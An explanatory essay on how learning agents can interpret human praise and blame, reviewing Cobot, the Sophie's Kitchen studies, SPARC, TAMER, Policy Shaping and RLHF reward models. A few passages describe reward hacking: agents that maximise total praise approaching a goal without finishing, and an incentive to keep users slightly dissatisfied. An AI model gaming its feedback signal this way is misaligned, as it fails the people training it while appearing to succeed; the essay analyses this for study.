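# Human feedback as policy-dependent guidance rather than a fixed reward signal

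## What praise and blame can mean to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical signal. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces the signal. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) uses the term "interactive shaping" for the branch of the field in which the signal comes from a person who watches the agent and expresses approval or disapproval by key, mouse or voice. This approach is attractive because people who cannot program can still teach the agent.

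Suppose a woman is teaching a small wheeled robot to come to her. The robot turns in her direction and she says "good". The software records a number, say +1, and the time it arrived. The robot could treat this number as a reward to maximise, a score for the turn, a sign that the turn was better than its usual behaviour, or a hint about where to go next. The designer has to choose an interpretation, which may differ from what the trainer meant. Most early designers treated the number as an ordinary reward. Studies between 2006 and 2019 then found that trainers do three things a fixed reward rule would not: they reward actions the agent has not yet taken, praise more than they criticise, and judge an action against what the learner usually does.

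Knox and Stone distinguish the task objective, which is what the person wants (here, a robot that comes when wanted), from the learning objective, which is the quantity the algorithm tries to increase. The agent has no access to the task objective, and it can do very well on the learning objective while failing completely at the task.

### The vocabulary

A state is a description of the agent's situation, such as a robot's position and heading. An action is something the agent can do there. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. If the policy involves chance, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. After each action, the agent enters a new state, and a reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what just happened. In the standard setting the reward function is fixed, so the same action in the same state with the same result always gets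 the same reward, however well or badly the agent behaves otherwise.

The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic, while at γ = 1 a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as the next one. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is 1 at γ = 0 and 10 at γ = 0.9. How far-sighted a given γ makes the agent depends on the length of a step. Knox and Stone mention a prosthetic arm controller that used γ = 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its full value.

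The value of a state, V^π(s), is the expected return from starting in state s and following policy π. The action value, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, even if a is not the action π would give, and follows π from then on. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, explains that V is the average of the Q-values in a state, weighted by the probability of each action under π.

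V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

The advantage of an action is its distance from that average:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the agent usually does in that state. A mediocre action can have a positive advantage if the agent usually does something worse, and it loses that advantage as the agent improves.

Each of these quantities has a version for the best possible policy, marked with a star. V*(s) and Q*(s,a) are the expected returns of an agent that behaves optimally from then on, and the optimal advantage is

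A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Since V*(s) equals the largest Q* in the state, A* is zero for a best action and negative for every other. *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (Harmon, Baird and Klopf, 1994) is an early paper that uses "advantage" in a similar sense. Its algorithm stores for each action an estimate of how much that action would raise the expected return over the action currently considered best. Regret is A* with the sign reversed. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines the regret of a single step as V*(s) − Q*(s,a) and the regret of a longer stretch of behaviour as the sum over its steps.

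### One state, three actions

A small example shows how much A^π and A* can differ. In one state, three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. The learner already acts optimally everywhere else and does not return to this state, so what it does here does not change the Q-values.

A beginner picks the first action 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The value of the state under that policy is 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.03, so the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1.03, or roughly +1. An expert that picks the third action 98% of the time has a state value of 2.97, so the middle action has an advantage of roughly −1. The middle action's optimal advantage is 2 − 3 = −1 in both cases, because the best policy does not depend on who is learning. The table gives rounded figures and adds a learner that picks each action equally often.

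| | First action | Middle action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Advantage for the beginner | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Advantage for a learner that chooses evenly | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Advantage for the expert | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Optimal advantage, any learner | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Regret, any learner | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A trainer who says "good" when the beginner takes the middle action and "bad" when the expert takes it is consistent if she is reporting A^π. Her feedback is contradictory only if each state and action must have one fixed number, as some algorithms assume. If such an algorithm averages the two signals, it will assign the middle action a value near zero, which is wrong for both learners.

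The rows for the expert and for the optimal advantage are identical and contain no positive numbers. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out more generally, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, that once the policy is optimal, all feedback that follows the advantage is zero or negative. A trainer who keeps praising a learner that already does everything right is therefore not literally reporting advantage. She may be adding a constant for encouragement, or confirming that the lesson is over.

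### Four readings of "good"

The most direct way to interpret "good" is as a reward to accumulate. The designer uses the trainer's numbers as the reward function and lets a standard algorithm maximise the return. An action that earned no praise itself then gains value if it tends to lead to a state where praise follows. This is powerful when the numbers are suitable as rewards, since the trainer can praise the outcome and leave the agent to work out the route. But the trainer must then do the work of a reward designer. MacGlashan and colleagues write that she must take care that her feedback contains no unanticipated exploits, which limits how she can teach. The woman with the robot might praise every movement that brings it nearer. A robot that maximises total praise can then gain more by continuing to approach without ever arriving, and later experiments did produce this failure.

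A designer can instead treat the number as a label on the last action. The trainer is assumed to have already considered the action's consequences, so her "good" is a complete verdict on it. The agent learns to predict the verdict for each action and takes the action with the best prediction. It does not sum future feedback, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Knox and Stone built their TAMER framework, which learns from human feedback alone, on this principle. In the three-action example, labels of 1, 2 and 3 would be enough, as would any other numbers in the same order. The labels do have to keep that order while the agent learns. A trainer whose verdict on the middle action slides from +1 to −1 is giving the same action a different label.

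The third possibility is that a trainer who says "good" is comparing the action with the learner's current behaviour, so the number is an estimate of A^π. The agent should then shift its policy towards the action by an amount that depends on the number, and silence means "no change needed". MacGlashan and colleagues defend this reading, but acknowledge that the trainer cannot see π directly and has to estimate it from the actions she has watched. Two trainers who started watching at different times could honestly disagree about whether a given turn was an improvement.

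"Good" can also be advice about the next action. The robot has stopped at a fork with its camera pointing left, and the woman says "good" to mean "yes, that way". None of the other readings covers this use. An algorithm that credits praise to whatever the robot did last will reinforce stopping. Trainers in a simulated kitchen often gave this kind of feedback.

A person can change what she means by her feedback. She may use "good" as advice in the first minute and as a comparison in the tenth, but the software receives +1 both times.

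Many newer systems collect pairwise preferences, in which a person sees two short stretches of behaviour, or two answers from a language model, and chooses the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits a reward model, a function that gives a number to behaviour, so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible, and then trains the agent to maximise those numbers. The designer still faces the same problem, because a person's choice may reflect the rewards collected in each stretch or the quality of the decisions in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that if people judge decisions, the function that RLHF learns is closer to the optimal advantage function, A*, than to a reward.

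### Cobot, an agent that maximised praise

Early systems treated feedback as reward because reinforcement learning already had algorithms that could improve a policy from a stream of numbers alone, and a person can supply those numbers. One such system was the chat-room agent Cobot, which *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as the first software agent to learn in this way from both human reward and human punishment.

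Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world founded in 1990, where users moved between rooms and typed verbs to talk, joke and express feelings. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty people. At first it only answered when someone addressed it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *Cobot*, wanted it to act on its own initiative, but they doubted that anyone could write rules for when a remark would be welcome, because such rules would be inaccurate and soon out of date. So they gave Cobot nine possible actions and let the users train it. It could stay silent, start a topic of conversation in one of four ways, start a "roll call" (a local word game in which people declare that they share a sentiment) in one of two ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. It chose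 an action every few minutes on average, to avoid spamming the room.

Users could type the verbs "reward" and "punish" at any time. Cobot also accepted verbs that people in LambdaMOO already used with each other, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker signals of the same kind. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), a longer account of the same experiment, gives the rule for assigning credit. Cobot applied any feedback to its most recent self-initiated action, and the algorithm then backed it up to previous states and actions, as it would with any reward. Knox and Stone give Cobot's discount factor as 0.7, which is low compared with agents that have a programmed reward, since those rarely use less than 0.9. At 0.7, praise that came five actions later counted for about 17% of its value.

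The rule for assigning credit was rough. Cobot still answered people as it had before, and the learning algorithm did not control its replies. When some users rewarded or punished those replies, the algorithm credited the feedback to Cobot's most recent self-initiated action.

Isbell and colleagues also had to decide whose praise counted. They had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and act on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room, partly because they expected a few people to do most of the training. They were right. Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 self-initiated actions and received 3,171 pieces of feedback from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback twenty times or fewer, while User M gave it 594 times.

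For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random choice, which is unsurprising with so little data. But Cobot did learn the preferences of its devoted trainers. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for User M chose them with probability 0.99. User S preferred social commentary, and after only 69 pieces of feedback, Cobot's policy for User S chose it with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. When User M entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted markedly towards User M's tastes.

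The average reward that Cobot received fell over the five months, which would be a sign of failure in an ordinary reinforcement learning experiment. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that users' tastes changed. Novelty mattered a lot in LambdaMOO, and a trick that amused people in May could irritate them by August. They write that "we do not have a fixed, consistent reward function". The other is that users stopped commenting once they got what they wanted. User M and User S both gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, although Cobot was matching their preferences increasingly well.

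The second explanation is awkward for the reward reading. If contented users fall silent, an agent that maximises total praise would do better to keep its users slightly dissatisfied than to satisfy them. Isbell and colleagues report no such behaviour, which would have been hard to learn from such sparse feedback, but the incentive follows from the learning objective. On the comparison reading, the silence is expected. Once a policy picks roll calls 99% of the time, the advantage of another roll call is close to zero, so a trainer who reports advantage has almost nothing to report.

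That is still weak evidence for the comparison reading. MacGlashan and colleagues, who cite Cobot among several cases of feedback that tapers off, acknowledge that tired trainers would produce the same pattern. Boredom would too in LambdaMOO, where users could leave at any time. Isbell and colleagues thought the experiment was virtually impossible to replicate because it depended on one community at one time.

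## The Sophie's Kitchen studies of rewards given in advance

Isbell and colleagues credited every reward and punishment to whatever Cobot had last done on its own initiative. That rule rests on the assumption that people use a reward channel only to judge what the learner has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). They built Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a player teaches a simulated robot to bake a cake. The game logged every reward together with what the robot was doing at the time, and the players explained themselves in interviews afterwards.

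### The game

Sophie, the robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another object in front of it. To bake the cake, it must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Some actions, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt in a "disaster", and Sophie starts again.

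The task is hard for a robot that begins by acting at random. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), lists one sequence of 28 actions that produces a cake.

The game gave a few rewards: −1 for a disaster, −0.04 for each ordinary step to discourage long sequences, and a positive reward for a finished cake. The rest came from the player, who could click and drag the mouse at any moment to send a reward between −1 and +1. Clicking on an object made the reward about that object, and clicking anywhere else made it about the whole scene. The game logged this difference, but the learning algorithm did not use it and applied both kinds of reward to the action Sophie had just taken.

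The algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of Q(s,a) for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate for any action in that state. The learning rate α was 0.3, so each update moved the estimate 30% of the way towards the new evidence. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the player sends +1 when Sophie picks up the flour. Ignoring the small step penalty, the estimate for that action rises to 0.3. The next time Sophie turns to face the flour, part of this value passes back to the turn and raises its estimate to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07.

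The 0.75 in that sum is the discount factor γ. At that rate, the reward for a finished cake is worth about 0.04% of its full size at the first of the 28 actions. A player who gives no praise until the cake is finished therefore gives Sophie almost no help with the early steps.

### Rewards for an empty bowl

Eighteen people from the campus community played the game in the laboratory. Part of their pay depended on how well Sophie could bake afterwards. On average, they rated their machine learning experience 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. They received written instructions that they could not tell Sophie what to do, only give feedback. One player failed to teach the task, and a software error interrupted four others.

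Under the instructions, object rewards were supposed to concern the object Sophie had just used, but for eight of the 18 players, fewer than half did. Many players said they had clicked on the object they wanted Sophie to use next. Some others said they had not understood what an object reward meant to Sophie, so confusion may also have played a part.

Thomaz and colleagues then looked for a situation in which a reward could only be a hint. Suppose Sophie is facing the shelf and the player sends a positive reward to the empty bowl on it. The bowl was there, empty, when the game began, and no sensible way of baking the cake involves putting it back empty, so Sophie has done nothing with it that deserves praise. The reward makes sense as a hint, because picking up the bowl is a good next step. The same is true of the empty tray. Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the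 shelf.

The algorithm credited these hints to Sophie's last action. If Sophie had just put the eggs back on the shelf, it learned that putting the eggs back was good.

This is strong evidence that people wanted to guide Sophie, but it covers only part of the feedback they gave. The hints appeared in the object rewards, and the instructions described clicking on an object as a way to say "this is what I'm talking about". Pointing at a bowl is a natural way to ask someone to pick it up, but a reward for the whole scene doesn't point to any object. Players may also have meant some whole-scene rewards as hints, but these can't be told apart from praise for the last action in the log, because both would arrive in the same gap between two actions. The study therefore gives no estimate of how much ordinary praise and blame is meant to guide future actions.

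The fifteen also include people who did this only rarely. Thomaz and colleagues report that well over half of the players gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards this way. Some may have been praising Sophie for turning to face the right place, and clicked on the object only to show what they meant. Those rewards would be feedback on a past action, but the interviews make this explanation unlikely for most of the fifteen.

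### A separate click for guidance

In an early account of the game, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the learning algorithm: a guidance channel alongside the feedback channel, behaviour that shows the teacher what the robot is considering, and a response to errors. Thomaz first tested the guidance channel on its own. Players still sent rewards with the left mouse button, but they could no longer give object rewards. Clicking the right button drew a yellow square around an object, which the instructions explained as "Pay attention to this!"

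Each step of the new algorithm went as follows:

1. Sophie pauses for 1.5 seconds and waits for a guidance click on an object in front of it.
2. If a click comes, Sophie chooses at random among the available actions that involve that object. If no click comes, it chooses by its Q-values as before.
3. Sophie carries out the action, and the game leaves a short delay for the player to send a reward.
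4. The algorithm updates the Q-value of the action with whatever reward arrived.

When Sophie faces the shelf with empty hands, a click on the bowl leaves only one possible action, picking it up. The click affects what Sophie tries but does not directly change the Q-values. Sophie still has to learn from the reward whether the action was good, so a player who gives a bad hint can correct it a moment later with a negative reward.

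Eleven people played with guidance and 17 without. In another test, Thomaz trained all 20 robots herself, ten with guidance and ten without, on a shorter version of the task that left out the spoon. She sent a positive or negative reward after every action in both conditions, and in the guided condition she also clicked on the right object at every opportunity. The table gives the averages, where an attempt is a run that ends in a cake or a disaster.

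| | Players, no guidance | Players, guidance | Thomaz, no guidance | Thomaz, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 | 151.5 | 92.6 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 43.5 | 25.9 |

The guided players also had fewer failed attempts, 11.8 on average against 18.9. Their robots spent 72% of the time in states that lay on a reasonably direct route to the cake, compared with 60% for the other group. (Thomaz counted a route as direct if it was at most a quarter longer than the shortest one.)

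Guidance reduced the number of attempts by 30% in Thomaz's own test, which she intended to show the best case, and by 49% for ordinary players. One likely reason for the difference is that guidance has less to improve when the trainer judges every action correctly. The ordinary players with and without guidance may also have differed from the start. Thomaz says she assigned people at random in her later online experiments but does not say so for this one, and she describes the guided players as additional people she asked to play. If they took part at a different time, they may have been more experienced or more patient.

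A difference in recruits probably does not explain why the number of attempts halved. The test with a single trainer supports this conclusion, although she knew which result she was hoping for. For both comparisons, Thomaz used one-tailed statistical tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make it easier for a result to reach significance.

It is unsurprising that guidance helped, because a correct hint rules out most of the wrong actions. The more useful result is that ordinary players could use guidance well after reading two sentences of instructions. These measures leave out the extra time and effort guidance requires. At 1.5 seconds per action, the pauses in an average guided session add up to about nine minutes, and the player has two kinds of message to think about.

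### How players adapted to the learner

Players gave feedback at a rising rate over the first three quarters of training, although the experience with Cobot had led Thomaz and colleagues to expect a decline. Players averaged 0.77 rewards per action, far more than Cobot had received, and by the third quarter many were sending a reward after nearly every action.

The interviews suggest why. Several players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Q-learning makes this hard to notice at first, because the robot wanders fairly randomly and the effects of training show only when it starts again after a failure. Many players described Sophie as improving in "stages", which accurately describes the algorithm, although they had not been told how it worked. Giving more feedback only after seeing it work was unhelpful, however, because Q-learning gains more from early rewards.

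Many players tried object rewards at first but had stopped by the last quarter because the rewards "did not seem to be working". They were also right about this, since an object reward had exactly the same effect as any other reward. The amount of anticipatory feedback in a log therefore depends on the algorithm that is learning from it. If the algorithm makes no use of hints, people will stop giving them, and a designer who looks only at the end of the log might conclude that they never wanted to give any.

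The rise in feedback in Sophie's Kitchen is consistent with the decline that Isbell and colleagues saw, since the Sophie's Kitchen players had a single paid session of less than an hour. The counts also don't show whether people judge the same action differently as the learner's policy changes, because they record how often players gave feedback but not which actions it was about.

In a further online experiment, Thomaz made use of the attention players paid to the learner. Before acting, Sophie now looked at each object it might use next, and it looked around for longer when several actions seemed equally good. Compared with people who played without this cue, players gave more guidance when Sophie had many options and less when it had few, which is a better use of a teacher's effort. It also means that a player's silence depended partly on how certain Sophie looked, and that has little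 to do with whether its next action was good.

### What should follow a negative reward

The players in the first study sent more positive than negative rewards. Thomaz and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that Sophie seemed to ignore the negative ones. When a Q-learning robot receives −1, it lowers one number in a table and carries on. The change affects what it does when it next returns to the state it has just left, which may be many steps later.

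Thomaz argues that this ignores part of the teacher's message. A positive reward only requires the learner to remember that the action was good. A negative reward means that the action was bad, and usually also that the teacher wants the learner to abandon what it is doing. Thomaz therefore gave Sophie an "undo" response. If the last reward was below −0.25 and the last action was reversible, Sophie reversed it by turning back, putting down what it had picked up, or picking up what it had put down. Using one object on another had no undo, since Sophie could not, for example, take the flour back out of the bowl. Sophie updated its Q-values as usual, whether or not it undid the action.

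Ninety-seven people tested this online in a shorter game without the bowl and spoon, and the website randomly assigned them to a version. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal took up the same idea in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007). With the undo response, the average number of failed attempts fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and failures before the first cake fell from 6.4 to 3.9. Sophie reached its first cake after 165 actions instead of 209. Total actions fell only from 256 to 224. Even on a one-tailed test, the p-value for that difference was 0.095, so it could easily be chance.

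Because of random assignment, this experiment gives better evidence that the change in the algorithm caused the improvement than the guidance experiment does. It is weaker evidence about what the players meant, because stepping back after a mistake moves Sophie away from disasters even if the player meant only "that was wrong".

Thomaz also built Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned tasks such as switching on a set of buttons from a teacher's speech and gestures. When the teacher gave negative feedback on its attempt at a task, Leonardo stayed where it was and let the teacher lead it through the missing steps. It then rejected its old idea of the goal and kept the corrected attempt as a positive example. Leonardo therefore took "no" to mean "you haven't finished", whereas the robot in Sophie's Kitchen took it to mean "go back". Either interpretation can be right, and Thomaz expected that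 a learner would need both responses, but a reward of −1 doesn't indicate which one the teacher wants.

### Letting the teacher choose the action

People also criticise actions before they happen. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a child and a dog who have done nothing wrong yet but draw strong disapproval for what they are obviously about to do. A robot that can learn from this kind of feedback can avoid a catastrophe without first experiencing one. But the teacher must be able to see what the robot intends and have time to react.

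In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) built a system called SPARC around this idea. They compared it in Sophie's Kitchen with the version in Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article, which combined rewards with guidance, gaze and the undo response. The original program was not available, so they wrote their own.

With SPARC, Sophie looks at the object or place involved in the action it plans to take, then waits two seconds. If the teacher does nothing, Sophie goes ahead, and the software gives the action a reward of 0.25. If the teacher clicks on something else, Sophie takes the corresponding action instead, which earns 0.5. The rejected action gets no reward, and the teacher never has to send a reward. Guidance had narrowed Sophie's choice to one object, while SPARC lets the teacher decide every action, including where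 Sophie should turn.

Forty people used both systems, for three sessions each, and half began with SPARC. After each session, Sophie tried to bake a cake alone and scored a point for each of six stages it completed. Scores were significantly higher with SPARC, whichever system people used first. In the first session, the median teaching time was 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 with the older system. People also reported a lower workload with SPARC, and more than half taught the whole task without a disaster in their last session with it. Thirty-eight of the 40 preferred SPARC, and about half of all participants cited control as a reason for their preference. Ten people thought the older system was more natural, some because it was harder to control.

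In Senft and colleagues' study, only 12.5% of the participants taught the full task with rewards and guidance, although nearly everyone in the first Sophie's Kitchen study had succeeded with rewards alone. Senft and colleagues point out that their participants knew less about machine learning than those in the first study, averaging 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also found that people did not reward correct actions consistently.

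This inconsistency did more harm in Senft and colleagues' version of the game than in the original. Ordinary Q-learning passes value back from later states to earlier ones, so a later reward can make up for a step the player forgot to reward. Senft and colleagues removed this feature because they wanted everything Sophie learned to come from the teacher. Every correct step then needed its own reward, which SPARC supplied automatically but players using the older system had to remember to give. Their Sophie also always took the action with the highest value, which made it less likely to leave a loop by chance. They acknowledge that ordinary Q-learning would have performed better.

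The experiment changed several things at once. SPARC gave people more control, but it also removed the work of sending rewards and covered actions that a guidance click could not. A fairer test of control alone would have kept ordinary Q-learning and let the older system reward any action that the player did not punish. An expert's results suggest that control matters in its own right. One of the researchers followed the best possible strategy with both systems and succeeded every time. Teaching with rewards and guidance took 4.5 minutes, and Sophie hit 3.2 disasters on average. Teaching with SPARC took 36 seconds, with no disasters, because the teacher could stop each bad action before it happened.

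The participants' preference for control also helps to explain why players in 2006 rewarded the empty bowl. They wanted to give instructions but had no channel for them, so they tried to send them as rewards. When Senft and colleagues provided a channel for instructions, almost everyone liked it better. This is a reason for designers to give people a separate way to say what should happen next, since an algorithm would struggle to recover it from positive and negative numbers.

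SPARC still has to interpret silence. In the study, 37.5% of participants let Sophie bake a complete cake without intervening, to check that the robot was ready for the test, and their silence was real approval. But if a teacher looks away for two seconds and Sophie does something wrong, the software gives that action the same 0.25 reward. Senft and colleagues found that such slips could leave Sophie turning left and right in a loop until the teacher stepped in.

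## How TAMER treats feedback as a verdict on the last action

Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which treats feedback as a complete verdict on what the agent has just done. By design, each correct step needs its own reward, as it did in Senft and colleagues' version of Sophie's Kitchen.

### From a key press to a choice of action

When a person gives feedback, a TAMER agent works out which recent actions it was about, updates a model that predicts the person's feedback, and then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

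In fast tasks, the agent may act several times before the trainer can press a key, so it can be unclear which action her feedback refers to. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat the trainer's delay as random and give each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that she meant it. They rule out delays below 0.2 seconds because people cannot respond that quickly.

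In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, a simulated car acted about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that the delay between an action and the trainer's feedback was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. When the trainer presses the "good" key, each action therefore gets credit equal to the fraction it fills of the 0.4-second window that ended 0.2 seconds before the key press.

| Time before the key press | Car's action | Overlap with the window | Credit |
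|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | Push right | None | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | Push right | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | Push left | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | Push left | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Pushing left therefore gets 75% of the credit and pushing right gets 25%.

The second step is supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. Knox and Stone write the person's feedback function as H(s,a) and the agent's estimate of it as Ĥ(s,a). In their experiments, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state and the action. After each piece of feedback h, the agent adjusts the weights w:

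w ← w + α (h − w·f) f

Here f is the sum of the recent actions' features, each multiplied by its action's credit, w·f is the feedback the model predicted, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the model has two features, one for each direction, with both weights at zero and α at 0.01. After feedback of +1, the weight for "left" rises to 0.0075 and the weight for "right" to 0.0025. The real features also described the car's situation, so each update mainly affected predictions for similar situations. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent makes no update, because she may have looked away or been satisfied and left.

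The third step, taking the action with the highest prediction, amounts to setting γ to 0, which is the first instruction in Knox and Stone's recipe for turning Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, into TAMER. The agent also doesn't explore randomly. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer can punish that action until another has a higher prediction, but this fails if she doesn't know a better action exists.

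Setting γ to 0 makes more work for the trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledge that algorithms that seek long-term reward require less work from the trainer when they succeed, but are harder to design. Later experiments showed another reason to set γ to 0. Trainers praise so freely that an agent adding up future praise may avoid finishing the task.

### Tetris and mountain car

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris. The agent chose where each piece should land, at less than one piece per second. The trainer could judge each placement while the next piece fell, so the program did not need to divide each judgment among several earlier placements.

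Of the nine people who trained agents, five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. They had two practice runs before the one that counted, which they were told would take about 15 minutes. The agents did not receive the game's score. Knox and Stone compared the results with other researchers' published figures for agents that learned from the score alone.

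| Method | Lines cleared per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the others, but the best of them eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. TAMER is a good choice when mistakes during learning have serious consequences and moderate skill is enough.

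In the mountain car task, a car between two hills has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one of them. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes per agent, and Knox and Stone discarded each person's first agent as practice. They compared the rest with two Sarsa agents, one tuned to do well over three episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the three-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They also beat the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent.

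This advantage is smaller than in Tetris, but the comparison is stricter because Knox and Stone ran and tuned Sarsa themselves. However, the trainers had knowledge that Sarsa lacked. Fifteen of the 19 were computer scientists, who were instructed to drive the car themselves until they knew a nearly optimal strategy.

### Hints and rising standards

TAMER treats feedback as a comment on what the agent just did, so the trainer doesn't have to worry about how her praise adds up over time. But it assigns credit only to past actions. If the trainer in the example pressed "good" because she wanted the car to start pushing right, but it had been pushing left for the past second, TAMER would give all the credit to pushing left.

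Knox and Stone dealt with this by telling the mountain car trainers not to reinforce an action "that you anticipate but has not occurred", and the Tetris trainers to wait until a move was complete. TAMER's first results therefore come from people who had been asked not to reward or punish actions in advance, as most players in Sophie's Kitchen had done unprompted. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network and needed only 15 minutes of feedback to train an agent that played the Atari game Bowling better than people. Like TAMER, it does not apply feedback to actions that start after the feedback is given.

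Ĥ also omits the learner's policy. Its only inputs are a state and an action, so it cannot represent a trainer who judges the same action differently as the agent improves. Knox and Stone expected trainers to do this. In their 2008 paper, they call human reward functions "moving targets" because trainers raise their standards as performance improves. They addressed this with a learning method that gives recent feedback more weight, so that Ĥ can follow H as it changes.

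That works only if the predictions stay in the right order while they change. In the state with three actions worth 1, 2 and 3, a trainer who reports advantage gives a beginner about +1 for the middle action and +2 for the third. Once the learner nearly always picks the third action, its advantage is close to zero. If the trainer then gives no feedback, TAMER makes no update and keeps the correct order. If she gives praise of 0.1 each time, the prediction for the third action drops from 2 towards 0.1, passing below the prediction of 1 for the middle action. The agent then returns to the middle action, although she never criticised the third. MacGlashan and colleagues later saw a robot unlearn a behaviour that its trainer had rewarded.

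The Tetris instructions even encouraged feedback that depends on the agent's policy. They suggested that if the agent wasn't doing what the trainer wanted, she could punish more and reward less until it made the desired move, then reward that move heavily. A trainer who follows this advice judges a mediocre move more harshly because of what the agent usually does.

### Feedback as evidence about the right policy

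A different way to learn from feedback is to ask which policy the trainer has in mind, and treat each signal as evidence about it. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the teacher knows the right action but that her signals are sometimes wrong. C is the probability that a signal is correct. Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received in a state, minus the number of "wrong" labels. The probability that the action is optimal is then

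C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is correct, and two give 0.94. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out and leave it at 0.5. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that counting labels still converts them into values. It does, but these values measure confidence. A second "right" makes the agent surer that the action is correct, whereas in a system that adds up rewards it would make the agent rate the action more highly.

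If each state has only one optimal action, labels on the other actions count as well. The feedback policy π_F then gives action a a probability proportional to

C^(Δ for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

The agent also learns from the game's own score, which gives it a second set of probabilities, π_R. It multiplies the two sets together and chooses each action with probability proportional to the product.

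Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method by the fraction it achieved of the possible improvement over learning without feedback. With perfect feedback after every action, Policy Shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for a method that added the feedback to the game's reward. With feedback after half the actions and 80% of it correct, Policy Shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but slightly lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). The teacher in these tests was a program whose errors were random, as the formula assumes, so the results are little evidence of how people teach.

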